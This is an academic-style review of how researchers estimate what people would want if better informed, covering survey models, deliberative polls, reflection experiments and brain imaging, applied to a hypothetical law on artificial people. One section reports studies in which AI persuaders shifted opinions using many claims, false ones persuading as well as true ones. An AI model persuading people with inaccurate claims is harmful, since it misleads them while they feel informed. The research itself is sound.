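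Weighting the groups by their true shares of the population matters most when informed people disagree. Suppose that 80% of informed people in A support a different policy, but only 20% of informed people in B do. The weighted estimate is 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 20% = 56%. If only a tenth of A and two fifths of B are informed, a poll of informed people would overrepresent B, with six members of A for every 16 of B, and measured support would be 36%.

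### Findings from real surveys

In *Information Effects in Collective Preferences*, Althaus (1998) applied the method to policy questions from the American National Election Studies of 1988 and 1992. He concluded that unequal knowledge can significantly distort polls, making the public look more progressive on some issues and more conservative on others than an equally well-informed public would be. Ahlstrom-Vij summarises the larger results in Althaus's 2003 book. Across all the questions, the estimate differed from the survey by an average of 6.5 percentage points. The simulated public was more dovish on foreign policy and less conservative on the environment and equal rights, but more conservative on morality and on the limits of government.

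The average change for individuals was 12.8 points, about twice the net change, because changes in opposite directions partly cancel out. Likewise, in the two-group example, members of A move by 20 points and members of B move by five the other way, an average of 14, but total support moves by only ten.

Larry Bartels (1996) had earlier estimated how fully informed Americans would have voted in six presidential elections. Incumbents did almost five points better, and Democrats almost two points better, than they would have done with a fully informed electorate. The same candidate would have won each time. Later researchers found larger effects in countries where voters have more parties to choose from:

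- André Blais and colleagues (2008) simulated six Canadian elections and found that the outcome would probably have changed in one.
- Henrik Oscarsson (2007) found the same for two of six Swedish elections.
- Kasper Hansen (2009) found that the same coalitions would have governed after two Danish elections. In one of them, though, doubling voters' knowledge would have nearly doubled support for the Conservatives.
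- Yosef Bhatti (2010) studied European Parliament elections in Denmark, Finland and Sweden, and found several parties whose support changed by ten points or more.

Ahlstrom-Vij himself analysed the British referendum of 2016 on leaving the European Union. He used a 2017 survey of 2,194 people that included six knowledge questions, and fitted his main model to the 1,467 with complete answers. In the survey data, 49.4% had voted Remain, compared with 48.1% in the referendum itself. His three models differ in which characteristics they hold fixed:

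| Characteristics held fixed | Estimated informed support for Remain | Change from the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Background, without party or union membership | 55.7% | +6.3 points |
| Background, party and union membership | 54.5% | +5.1 points |
| The same, plus an authoritarianism score | 51.9% | +2.5 points |

All three models shift opinion towards Remain, so the direction of the shift is more credible than any one estimate of its size, which depends heavily on the choice of model. Even with a perfect model, a poll of 1,467 people has a margin of error of about 2.6 points in either direction, so the third estimate does not establish whether an informed public would have had a Remain majority.

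### Whether knowledge causes the difference

The calculation treats the difference in opinion between informed and uninformed people as the effect of information. That is right only if people with the same recorded background would think alike once they had the same knowledge. They may not, because people who do well on a politics quiz tend to differ from others in ways the survey did not record. They may be more curious, more trusting of institutions or less drawn to strong leaders. They may also have learned about politics because of their opinions, since someone who wants a law changed has a reason to find out who can change it.

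In the two-group example, suppose information explains only half of each gap and unmeasured traits explain the rest. Informing everyone would then lower support to 60% in group A and raise it to 42.5% in group B. Total support would be 53%, a majority again. The survey data cannot distinguish this situation from the one in which informed support is 48%.

Adding more characteristics to the model can correct the estimate, but it can also remove part of the effect that researchers are looking for. In the British case, holding authoritarianism fixed cut the estimated effect by half. If authoritarian people just learn less about politics, this correction is right. But Ahlstrom-Vij argues that becoming informed early in life can affect whether someone develops an authoritarian disposition. In that case, knowledge changes opinion partly by making people less authoritarian, and a model that holds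 authoritarianism fixed leaves out that part of the effect. A survey taken at a single time can't settle which explanation is closer to the truth, so researchers have to make a judgment. They could learn more by following the same people for years and comparing their opinions before and after they become informed.

Random assignment deals with unmeasured traits more directly. In *Political Ignorance and Collective Policy Preferences* (2001), Martin Gilens gave some randomly chosen survey respondents facts relevant to particular policies, such as the recent trend in crime or the share of the federal budget that goes to foreign aid. The facts significantly changed their opinions on those policies.

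Gilens's result supports the idea behind the informed-opinion estimate but exposes a weakness in the usual way of calculating it. The facts had their greatest effect on people who already had high general knowledge of politics. These people would have counted as informed on a general quiz, yet they had not known the facts relevant to the policy. Setting everyone's *K* to 1 on such a quiz therefore doesn't predict what people would think if they knew those facts. Ahlstrom-Vij defends general quizzes by arguing that people who know a lot about one area of politics usually know a lot about others. This makes a general quiz a reasonable way to rank people by knowledge, but high scorers can still be badly informed about a particular issue such as foreign aid.

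Other experiments found that facts had less effect. James Kuklinski and colleagues (2000) reported that people who confidently held false beliefs about welfare were hard to correct with facts, and Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler (2010) found that corrections of political misperceptions often failed. These results count against assuming that any true statement will change opinions. They are weaker evidence about long-term learning, because a sentence from an interviewer conveys very little knowledge. As Ahlstrom-Vij points out, following Althaus, well-informed people also have habits of thought and background knowledge that take a long time to acquire. The survey estimate may capture the effects of these habits, but it mixes them with the effects of whatever made people want to learn. The experiments isolate the effect of facts, but they test only a few facts over a few minutes.

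When both methods show opinion shifting in the same direction, each makes up for some of the other's weakness. If an experiment finds no change where the survey estimate predicts a large one, unmeasured traits become a more likely explanation for the difference, although slow learning could also explain it.

### Estimating informed opinion about artificial people

To apply the method to the law that lets owners hurt artificial people, a researcher could add a quiz to an ordinary opinion survey. Gilens's findings suggest that the quiz should cover what scientists know about pain and consciousness rather than general political knowledge, such as who leads the Senate. It could also ask people to identify the main arguments for and against the law, since someone can know the science without having heard either side's case. Supporters and opponents of the law should both approve the questions,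 as they would approve the briefing in an experiment.

The result would cover only some of the ways an extrapolation improves a person. A quiz can measure knowledge of facts and, less well, familiarity with arguments, but not how honestly people have examined their own motives. Even a perfect score falls far short of Mansbridge's standard, because nobody has lived with artificial people under either law.

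The model also keeps each person's religion, party and income fixed. Ahlstrom-Vij does this so that the result describes the same people with more knowledge. Under CEV, though, someone might change their religion or party as they learned and reflected. An estimate that holds these fixed covers only what people with their present commitments would want if they knew more. Researchers can see how much the estimate depends on this choice by running the model with and without these variables, as Ahlstrom-Vij did for party and union membership. They should register their measures and the list of models beforehand.

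The available choices also stay fixed, as they do in any survey with a set list of options. Election simulations estimate how informed people would have voted among the parties that existed, but parties would probably have offered something different to an informed electorate.

Some groups may contain hardly anyone with a perfect score. If only three of 200 respondents without secondary education answer every question correctly, the prediction for informed members of that group comes mostly from the assumed shape of the curve. Larger samples help, and Ahlstrom-Vij cites a rule of thumb that a sample should include at least ten respondents for each number the model estimates. His main model estimates 67 numbers, so it needed at least 670 respondents. Adding an interaction between knowledge and every background characteristic would nearly double that minimum. Researchers should also report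 how many people in each group came close to the maximum score, and check whether the result changes when they set everyone's knowledge to a level that many members of each group have reached.

Despite these weaknesses, the method is cheap, and it can reuse surveys that already contain knowledge questions. It works best for testing claims about the direction in which views would change. Suppose that within most groups and countries, informed people are less willing than less informed people to accept cruelty to artificial people, and that this holds under several reasonable models. It then becomes less likely that reflection would make people more willing to accept it. A stronger test would be to inform a random sample and see whether its members' views change as the estimate predicts. Patrick Sturgis has made this comparison using deliberative polls.

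## Experiments that give people facts, arguments and time

The informed-opinion estimate compares people who already differ in knowledge, so unrecorded traits may explain its results. In an experiment, researchers avoid this problem by choosing at random who gets a briefing on artificial people. If the briefed and unbriefed groups' opinions then differ by more than chance would explain, the briefing or something that came with it caused the difference.

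Measuring the effect of a briefing requires a control group, because opinions can also change for other reasons. Suppose the briefed group's acceptance of the law that lets owners hurt artificial people falls from 40% to 30% over a weekend. Some of that fall could be due to a popular film about an abused robot that came out on the Saturday, or to people thinking more about the questions after the first survey. A control group answers the same questions on the same days but isn't briefed. If its acceptance falls from 40% to 34%, the briefing changed acceptance by (30 − 40) − (34 − 40) = −4 points. The invented study required a change of five points, so the result is inconclusive, even though the briefed group's acceptance fell by ten.

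Control groups also help researchers avoid mistaking careless answers for moderation. Someone who scores a law 10 out of 10 can only repeat that score or lower it, so any carelessness in the second answer will look like a softening of extreme views. Researchers need a control group to measure how much softening would occur without the intervention.

If the control group stays at home, a difference between the groups might come from the facts, the discussion, or two days in friendly company. The invented study has its control group spend two days on an unrelated subject to rule out the company as an explanation. This is expensive, and the large experiment described below left its control group at home.

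### How a deliberative poll works

The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll, which combines an opinion survey with a weekend of briefing and discussion. *Considered Opinions*, an account of its use in Britain, contrasts it with an ordinary poll, which records what people think even if they have barely thought about the issue. A deliberative poll is meant to show what they would think if they knew more and considered the issue more seriously. Those views are preferences extrapolated a short way, through briefing and discussion run by organisers instead of through a computer model.

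Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, describe the procedure:

1. Pollsters draw a random sample of the population and survey it before anyone has seen any material.
2. An advisory committee whose members hold different views checks the briefing for accuracy and balance. The briefing sets out arguments for and against each proposal.
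3. The participants meet in one place, usually for a long weekend. Organisers assign them at random to small groups, whose moderators raise the arguments on each side and keep their own opinions to themselves.
4. Each group agrees on questions to put to panels of experts who disagree with one another.
5. Participants answer the original questionnaire again in private.
6. Where possible, a control group answers both questionnaires without receiving the briefing or joining the discussions.

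Citizens' assemblies and citizens' juries usually try to agree on a recommendation. Participants in a deliberative poll aren't asked to agree on one or to vote by a show of hands, so they have less reason to go along with their group. This lets researchers see whether individuals' views really moved closer together.

Organising all this costs far more than posting people a leaflet. Fishkin and colleagues justify the expense by pointing to polls that tested the parts separately, in which people who only received information changed their opinions little or not at all. This seems to conflict with Gilens's finding that a few facts can shift opinion on a policy. Perhaps the results differ because Gilens picked facts that bore directly on one policy, whereas readers of a general briefing have to work out for themselves what matters.

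Some research suggests that discussion should drive opponents further apart. Committed partisans tend to look for flaws in arguments against their side and accept arguments for it without much scrutiny. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that groups of like-minded people become more extreme, because most of the arguments they hear support the same side and members adjust their views to match their friends'. Fishkin and colleagues expected their design to prevent this because its groups are mixed, its materials cover both sides, and people who have to explain themselves to strangers have more reason to get things right.

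Both expectations could be correct in their own settings. The same voters might moderate their views in a mixed group and harden them among friends. This makes it difficult to extrapolate people as they would be if they had "grown up farther together", and anyone making a claim about CEV has to specify whose company people would develop in.

### America in One Room

In September 2019, 526 registered voters from across the United States spent a long weekend in Dallas for a deliberative poll called America in One Room. Participants scored 47 policy proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour), before and after discussing them in groups of about 13. A control group of 844 answered the same questions.

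Fishkin and colleagues classed 26 of the proposals as extremely polarised. On each of these, at least 15% of Democrats and 15% of Republicans had started at opposite ends of the scale, and most of those with an opinion in each party were on the same side as their party's extreme. The table gives average scores for five of them:

| Proposal | Democrats, before and after | Republicans, before and after | Gap, before and after |
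|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.30 → 2.39 | 7.05 → 4.72 | 3.75 → 2.33 |
| Keep protecting immigrants who came illegally as children | 8.74 → 9.25 | 4.64 → 6.11 | 4.10 → 3.14 |
| Raise the minimum wage to $15 an hour | 8.31 → 6.34 | 3.26 → 2.57 | 5.05 → 3.77 |
| Give every newborn a government-funded bond | 6.82 → 3.51 | 2.68 → 1.35 | 4.14 → 2.16 |
| Tax capital gains like wages | 6.35 → 6.49 | 4.61 → 4.58 | 1.74 → 1.91 |

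The parties moved closer together on 22 of the 26 proposals. Fishkin and colleagues count 19 of these changes as statistically significant, including one where the gap did not shrink significantly but both parties ended up on the same side. The control group's opinions hardly changed. Participants who started at 0 or 10 moved towards the opposing extreme on all 26 proposals. These changes remained significant after comparison with the control group, so they were more than the illusion of moderation described earlier.

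Politeness alone would not produce this pattern. Democrats became more opposed to admitting fewer refugees, and the gap between the parties closed because Republicans moved much further in the same direction. If people had just moved toward the views of those they had met, Democrats would have become less opposed. Both parties also became more opposed to bonds for newborns, and Democrats stopped supporting the idea even though one of their party's presidential candidates was promoting it.

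Averaged over the 26 proposals, the gap between the parties fell from about 3.9 points to 3.0, so roughly three quarters of the disagreement remained after the weekend. On the other 21 proposals, where the parties were less divided at the start, they moved significantly closer on only five.

Fishkin and colleagues think the weekend in Dallas worked because partisans had formed their views without seriously considering the other side's case. If so, people who already know each other's arguments well should converge less. Smith's utilitarian and contractualist have read each other's books, so a similar weekend would probably not bring their views much closer.

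Another possible explanation is that people became more open to arguments because they had come to like the people making them. Before the weekend, Democrats rated Republicans at about 19 degrees on a "feeling thermometer", where higher numbers mean warmer feelings, and Republicans rated Democrats at 20. Afterwards the ratings were 33 and 35. Since the control group met nobody, the experiment can't separate the effect of this liking from the effect of the arguments.

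### Whether the changes lasted

Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, questioned both groups again in July 2020, ten months after the weekend. They combined each person's answers on the 26 polarised proposals into scores from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). The participants' averages were:

| Subject | Before | Just after | Ten months later |
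|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
| Health care | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
| All 26 proposals | 4.14 | 3.87 | 4.05 |

Most of the movement had disappeared, and the rest was no longer distinguishable from the changes in the control group. The warmer feelings towards the other party had also faded.

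Fishkin and colleagues reply that this doesn't matter if the purpose is to consult the public, because the most useful opinion is the one people hold while the arguments are fresh. Memories fade, and participants go home to their usual friends and news. Someone interested in extrapolation can similarly reply that a full extrapolation would not let people forget what they had learned, so an opinion that reverts as they forget the facts is little evidence of what they would want if they still knew them.

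But people might also change back because they have had time to notice that the group swayed them. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by testing at the follow-up how much participants remember of the briefing. If opinions revert mainly among people who have forgotten it, that suggests the lost knowledge was responsible. If people who remember everything revert just as much, the setting probably had a lot to do with the original change. Researchers could also give half of the participants the briefing again and see whether their opinions return to what they were on the Sunday afternoon.

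One difference that did not fade was in voting intention. In October 2020, 59.5% of the remaining participants said they would vote for Joe Biden and 31.3% for Donald Trump, compared with 44.6% and 40.8% in the control group. Fishkin and colleagues attribute this to a "civic awakening". Participants followed the campaign more closely and were more likely to think their own opinions were worth hearing.

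This difference is hard to take at face value because the two groups differed slightly from the start. The share of people with no education beyond high school was about 11 percentage points higher in the control group, which also had more homeowners and slightly more conservative views. Fishkin and colleagues adjusted for such differences in their statistical models. They also estimated that the shift in policy views over the weekend raised the probability of intending to vote for Biden by about two percentage points. That is much smaller than the raw difference, but it covers only one way the weekend could have influenced votes.

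### Comparing the two methods on the same people

A deliberative poll surveys its participants before they learn anything, so researchers can also use those first answers to estimate informed opinion. *Knowledge and collective preferences* (Sturgis, 2003) made such an estimate and compared it with what the same respondents said after deliberating. Both methods indicated that political awareness strongly affects opinion across a range of prominent policy areas. This counts against the theory that people with little information use shortcuts, such as trusting a party they like, to reach the opinions they would hold if they were well informed.

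The estimate can't account for unmeasured traits, but a deliberative poll, like Gilens's experiments, can make up for this. The estimate is also a useful check on the poll, because a charming moderator can distort a weekend's discussion and the estimate relies on answers people gave before they arrived.

Still, two methods can both show that knowledge affects people's preferences but differ on how. To test a claim about extrapolated preferences, researchers therefore have to compare the methods' results for each law. If the estimate predicts that informed people would be less willing to accept the permissive law, but the weekend makes participants more willing, at least one method is misleading, and nobody should rely on the estimate for similar laws until they know why the results differ.

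### Moral argument and what people buy

People can change their opinion about a law without changing what they do, so it is useful to know whether moral argument also affects behaviour. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer tested this in *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (2020). They randomly assigned students in philosophy classes at the University of California, Riverside, to discuss the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Those who had discussed meat were later more likely to say that eating factory-farmed meat is wrong. They also bought less meat, according to campus dining card records, while the other group's purchases stayed much the same.

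Students buying lunch are unlikely to be performing for a researcher, so their purchases are stronger evidence than answers to a questionnaire. The result also bears on Yudkowsky's guess that most people would come to care about animals after enough thought, since these students gave up something they enjoyed. But the material they discussed argued for eating less meat. The study shows that a good one-sided case can change behaviour, but not what the students would have done after hearing an equally good case for eating meat.

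### Asking people to think harder

It is much easier to give people only time and a reason to think, without any new facts or arguments. In *On Second Thought*, Kneer, Colaço and colleagues (2021) tested whether this changes people's judgements about philosophical puzzles. Some philosophers dismiss surveys of ordinary people's intuitions because, they argue, respondents answer too quickly, and careful reflection would bring their answers closer to those of philosophers.

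One of the puzzles concerns Wanda, who reads the time from a station clock. The clock stopped days ago but happens to show the correct time when she looks. Most philosophers say that Wanda doesn't know what time it is, while other people are divided. Kneer and colleagues gave 179 people this puzzle, some of them under one of four conditions meant to encourage reflection:

- a 40-second delay before they could answer
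- a promise of double pay for the right answer (everyone in this group got the money)
- a warning that they would have to explain their answer in detail
- a mathematical puzzle beforehand, to put them in an analytical frame of mind.

None of these made a significant difference compared with a control group. People who took longer to answer did not answer differently, and neither did people who said they enjoyed analytical thinking. When Kneer and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with 264 people, the offer of extra pay moved answers away from the philosophers' view. They then tested other puzzles about knowledge, belief and the meaning of names. From five experiments with more than 1,800 participants, they conclude that people make the same judgements whether or not something prompts them to reflect.

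So a claim about extrapolated preferences should not rely heavily on "more time to think" if that means a minute alone with the question. Kneer and colleagues chose to test this limited kind of reflection rather than richer kinds, such as a dialogue in which someone raises objections and varies the example. Their first experiment could have missed a small effect, and none of the puzzles was about right and wrong, where people may have more to reconsider.

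Other evidence is less discouraging. *Reflective Reasoning & Philosophy*, a research review, finds reliable links between reflection and philosophical judgement among both laypeople and philosophers, although the links may depend on unidentified factors. Kneer and colleagues themselves cite a 2003 experiment by David Pizarro and others in which people judged some harmful acts differently when asked for their "most rational, objective judgment".

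Reflection might not make people kinder, either. David Rand and colleagues (2012) studied a game in which players could contribute to a common fund, and concluded that reflection can undermine a spontaneous impulse to cooperate. A large replication led by Samantha Bouwmeester in 2017 found little sign of the effect, so the earlier result gives no firm reason for pessimism. But anyone who predicts that people would treat artificial minds better after more thought should register that prediction beforehand, because the opposite result is possible.

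### Deliberation with an AI mediator

A deliberative poll needs a hotel, trained moderators and panels of experts, some of which software can replace. Fishkin and colleagues helped develop an online platform whose automated moderator runs video discussions in groups of about ten. By the time of their 2024 article, researchers had used it with random samples in Japan, Hong Kong, Chile, Canada and the United States, in one case with up to 1,000 people in 104 groups. This makes it more practical to test whether people in different countries who never meet move towards the same answer.

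*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler et al., 2024) describes the "Habermas Machine", a Google DeepMind system that writes statements for a group, whereas the automated moderator manages a conversation between people. Each member of a small group writes down their opinion on a question. A language model drafts several statements that might express the group's common ground, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The system combines the predicted rankings and shows the group the top-ranked drafts. Members criticise the leading statement, and the system revises it. Participants in Britain generally preferred the system's statements to those written by human mediators, and their opinions on the questions moved closer together.

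This has two weaknesses as a test of extrapolated preferences. The system selects statements because people will probably endorse them, and vague wording makes agreement easy, as it does in surveys. Researchers should therefore follow up by asking about concrete cases, such as whether an owner may erase an artificial person's memory.

The other weakness is that the procedure already contains an aggregation rule. Combining predicted rankings ignores how much people care, so one member's strong objection in a group of five may disappear from the final text unless the revision restores it. A study that used this method to test whether people's views converge would partly measure the effect of the rule. Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing members' private opinions before and after, as long as they do not treat the group's statement as the result.

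### When the messenger does the work

In every experiment in this section, people may change their minds because they encountered better reasons or because someone was good at persuading them. CEV is supposed to reflect only the first kind of change, but a questionnaire records both in the same way.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, show how much the messenger can matter. They asked people in Britain how far they agreed with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, then had each of them chat by text with a persuader who argued for it, usually for about a quarter of an hour. People in the control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The persuaders included winners of a persuasion tournament, professional charity canvassers, and debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition.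 They produced these average shifts in agreement, measured against the control group:

| Persuader | Shift in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems | 13.9 |

Support for the same set of policies therefore rose by about five points or about fourteen, depending on who argued for them. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to the various groups of human persuaders. If an experimenter used an AI to argue for the permissive law and acceptance rose by ten points, the rise would be almost no evidence of what people would want on reflection.

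Someone might reply that the AI simply gave people more of what an extrapolation is supposed to give them. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived within a second, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. It made roughly 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed it down and shortened its messages to match the debaters', it made about 12 claims and was no more persuasive than the coached debaters, which suggests that its advantage came from supplying more information.

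But false claims were associated with as much persuasion as true ones, and with as strong a feeling of having learned a lot. Across the different kinds of persuader, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. Participants' sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were inaccurate. So people who change their opinions and feel well informed after a conversation may know less than they did before.

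Hackenburg and colleagues did not randomly vary the number of claims directly, and they leave open why the number matters. Each claim might add a little weight, or a long list might be more likely to include the one argument that a particular person finds convincing. Both resemble responding to reasons, at least when the claims are true. People might instead treat the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong. That does not resemble responding to reasons, and a person who noticed themselves doing it would probably be embarrassed.

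Paying participants to act on their opinions helps to show that the opinions are sincere, but a persuader can change sincere opinions too. In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or a professional canvasser. Compared with a control conversation, the AI raised donations by 21.3% of the bonus and the canvassers raised them by 6.6%.

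### Separating reasons from persuasion

The most direct remedy is to have both sides argue equally well. Deliberative polls attempt this with vetted briefings and opposing experts. In Dallas, more than 90% of participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had tried to influence the group. A gifted participant could still have swayed one group, but with about 40 groups, the best speakers in most of them are unlikely to have held the same view. If researchers compare the groups and find that most moved in the same direction, the shared materials and arguments are a better explanation than individual talent, although biased materials would have the same effect.

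With an AI, researchers can go further and make the same advocate argue each side. Suppose it argues for the permissive law with one randomly chosen group, against it with another, and chats about gardening with a third. Compared with the gardeners, acceptance rises by 4 points in the first group and falls by 14 in the second. If being argued at adds the same push in either direction, the push is 9 points, because the two results are 18 points apart. The average of the two results, −5, is what remains when the pushes cancel out:

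- arguing for the law: −5 + 9 = +4
- arguing against it: −5 − 9 = −14.

The −5 is better evidence about reflection than either result alone, but it doesn't prove that the case against the law is more reasonable, because that case may just be more moving. The advocate may also argue one side less well. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that developers can choose which positions their models argue for, and a model trained to avoid defending cruelty would argue weakly for the permissive law. Supporters of the law should approve the arguments for it before the study begins, and independent checkers should remove false claims from both sides.

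Another common suggestion is to retest people after a delay, on the theory that they soon drop opinions they were talked into. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues got new answers from 2,782 of their participants. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

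Measuring only the immediate effect would have badly overestimated how much people's views had changed. But the retest doesn't cleanly separate the effect of reasons from the effect of persuasion. The AI kept at least as large a share of its effect as the humans did, although its rapid messages gave people less time to think of objections and so would be expected to have effects that faded faster. The changes in Dallas also faded, even though the weekend was designed to give both sides a fair hearing. Fading may show only that people forget, so a retest works best together with a check on what they still remember.

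Researchers can also ask people whether they endorse the way their views changed. People whom an advocate has won over will usually be glad of it, so a better test would first tell them that the advocate was instructed to persuade them, which of its claims were false, and what the other side would have said. If acceptance had risen by ten points and falls by eight after this disclosure, most of the change was of a kind people reject. The disclosure needs to include the missing arguments because merely labelling messages as AI-generated has not been found to make them less persuasive, as Hackenburg and colleagues note.

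Researchers can also ask participants, before anyone knows which way the discussion will push them, which procedures they would trust to improve their opinions, such as a balanced briefing, a weekend of discussion with strangers or an hour with a skilled advocate. A change of opinion then counts for more if the person approved of the procedure in advance and still approves of it after the disclosure. Some people may approve of the skilled advocate. Others may trust none of the procedures, and researchers should report their answers separately, because no available experiment gives them the improved conditions that an extrapolation is supposed to have.

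## Brain imaging as evidence of what people would want

Surveys and deliberation experiments depend on what participants say and do, but people can misjudge their own motives or give whichever answer sounds decent. Measuring preferences in the brain might avoid both problems. In 2011 Luke Muehlhauser, writing as lukeprog on LessWrong, argued that recent neuroscience bears on whether CEV is plausible. He wrote that brains encode preferences cardinally, in a natural unit of "action potentials per second". Action potentials are the brief electrical pulses with which neurons signal to other cells. On this view, if certain neurons fire 40 times a second when someone considers onions and 20 times for pineapple, that person wants onions twice as much. An AI could then measure how strongly everyone wants everything, which Muehlhauser hoped would get around Arrow's theorem.

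### Replies to the 2011 claim

Wei Dai objected to weighing people by whatever scale their brains use. He also thought lukeprog had picked the wrong problem, because economists already describe preferences with numbers but lack a common unit for comparing them between people. lukeprog replied that he did not know how to solve this and had meant to discuss only Arrow's theorem.

Another commenter, roystgnr, imagined someone who modified their own brain to multiply all their preference signals by 100. They would make the same choices as before but have 100 times as many "votes". In the earlier example, where 60 people prefer law A with strength 1 and 40 prefer law B with strength 3, one supporter of A who did this would outweigh 33 supporters of B. Nobody can do this today, but people's neurons may already fire at different rates for reasons unrelated to how much they care.

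Scott Alexander suspected that the signal measures something like "wanting", whereas CEV should start from something closer to "approving". Kaj Sotala, another contributor, found the neuroscience plausible but feared it dangerously oversimplified a very complex organ. He urged lukeprog to submit the claim to a journal, since economists would have good reason to examine it. Several readers could not find the evidence in the earlier post lukeprog had cited. One of them traced the claim to a few pages of a textbook by the neuroscientist Paul Glimcher. Glimcher's own laboratory has produced some of the strongest evidence against a fixed unit.

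### How a scanner detects a value signal

Counting action potentials usually requires electrodes inside the brain, so most of the relevant recordings come from monkeys. Studies of people mostly use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen. When neurons in a region become more active, nearby vessels deliver extra oxygen-rich blood over the next few seconds. The scanner can detect this change because blood's magnetic properties depend on how much oxygen it carries.

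Genevsky, Yoon and Knutson (2017), in *When Brain Beats Behavior*, used fMRI to study appeals for money on Kickstarter, a crowdfunding website where a project gets funded only if enough people contribute. They gave 30 people $5 each and showed them 36 real appeals for documentary films. Their method is typical of how researchers decode a value signal:

1. Show each appeal for eight seconds, then ask the participant whether to fund it. One randomly chosen decision counts for real money.
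2. Record an image of the whole brain every two seconds, divided into cubes about 3 millimetres wide. Correct the images for head movement and express each cube's signal as a percentage change from its own average.
3. Choose regions in advance from earlier research. The main ones here were the nucleus accumbens, a small structure deep in the brain that becomes active during excited anticipation, and the medial prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, which seems to combine different considerations into an overall value.
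4. Average the signal within each region during the seconds before the choice.
5. Fit a logistic regression, the kind of model used for informed-opinion estimates, to 80% of the decisions.
6. Use the model to predict the other 20%.

The second step already makes it hard to find a natural unit for how strongly people want things. Each cube contains a very large number of neurons, and the scanner measures only how far their combined signal departs from its usual level in that person during that session. If the signal rises 1% in both Ana's brain and someone else's, that doesn't necessarily mean they want something equally.

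Genevsky and colleagues tried to predict both their participants' choices and whether each project would reach its target on the internet some weeks later:

| Information used | Participants' own choices | Funding on the internet |
|---|---|---|
| What participants said and chose | 86.4% (ratings only) | 52.9% |
| Activity in the chosen regions | 57.8% | 59.1% |
| Both together | 85.7% | 56.5% |
| Activity across the whole brain | 58.7% | 67% |

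Brain activity predicted individual choices with 57.8% accuracy, only a little better than the 50% expected from guessing. If errors in both directions are equally common, such a prediction multiplies the odds by 0.578 / 0.422 = 1.37, which moves a probability of 0.50 to 0.58. A prediction from the ratings multiplies the odds by 6.4. This comparison favors the ratings, because participants gave them after choosing and may have adjusted them to match their choices. But adding the brain data to the ratings did not improve the predictions.

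Other results are in the same range. In *Appearance Matters*, Van der Laan, De Ridder and colleagues (2012) used brain activity to predict which of two food packages people would choose, and were right up to 61.2% of the time. That figure is for the most predictive brain regions, so it is probably a little optimistic.

### Predicting choices that nobody has made

CEV concerns many choices that nobody has faced, such as which law should govern artificial people. In *Neural Activity Reveals Preferences Without Choices*, Smith, Bernheim, Camerer and Rangel (2014) tested whether brain responses could predict choices that had not been observed. They recorded people's brain responses to various prospects while those people were not making decisions, and built models that linked the responses to choices. The models predicted choices about new items and by new groups of people accurately enough to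 show that the approach is feasible. Smith and colleagues recommend it where data on choices are missing or too limited for the usual methods.

A researcher might therefore scan people while they read about the permissive law and use a model trained on ordinary decisions to estimate how they would vote. This assumes that the link the model learned between brain activity and choice also holds for unfamiliar decisions. Researchers can partly check this by training a model on choices about snacks and testing it on choices about charities.

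A brain decoder is harder to validate if researchers are using it because they distrust both what people say and what they do. They have to train it on choices or reports, and its accuracy is how often it matches them. A decoder that always matched them would reproduce every mistake they contain. If it differed, researchers would need other evidence to tell whether its output reflected a deeper preference or an error.

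### Forecasting what a crowd will do

On the internet, 18 of the 36 projects reached their targets. The participants' choices and ratings did not help forecast which ones, but activity in their nucleus accumbens did. Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, which had helped predict what each participant would do, did not help forecast the internet results. Genevsky and colleagues suggest that people's first emotional reactions to a project are widely shared, but that people then weigh considerations differently.

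This gives modest support to Yudkowsky's hope that crude information about a few people might predict something about a population. But the evidence is thin, because there were only 36 projects and success varied greatly with the type of picture on the appeal. Projects illustrated with faces succeeded 83% of the time, those with text 50%, and those with places 17%. Predicting success for every face, failure for every place, and guessing at random for text would be right 72% of the time on average, better than any of the brain models. Nobody knew that rule beforehand, though, and Genevsky and colleagues report that their results did not change when they took the type of picture into account.

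Genevsky and colleagues repeated the study with 32 new participants and another 36 projects. The model based on brain activity was right 61.1% of the time, and the one based on behaviour 55.8%. They compared these figures with 50%, but only 14 of the new projects succeeded, so always predicting failure would also have been right 61.1% of the time. A separate regression is better evidence that the finding replicated, since it again linked nucleus accumbens activity to success on the internet.

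If their explanation is right, it is slightly discouraging for CEV. People would share an immediate reaction, which knowledge and argument seem most likely to change, and would differ in the part of a choice that resembles reflection. But these participants had a few seconds to consider films they had never heard of, so their disagreement is weak evidence of how much people would still disagree after years of thought.

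### Why firing rates do not supply a fixed unit

Some evidence favours the weaker half of lukeprog's claim, that brains rate different options on a single scale. *Single-Dimensional Human Brain Signals for Two-Dimensional Economic Choice Options* describes an experiment in which people chose between bundles containing different amounts of two milkshakes. In several regions, activity rose with how much a person preferred a bundle and stayed the same across different bundles that they liked equally. When participants bid for bundles instead of choosing between them, their preferences were the same, but activity in different regions tracked those preferences. Anyone trying to infer preferences from brain activity would therefore have to decide which regions to use.

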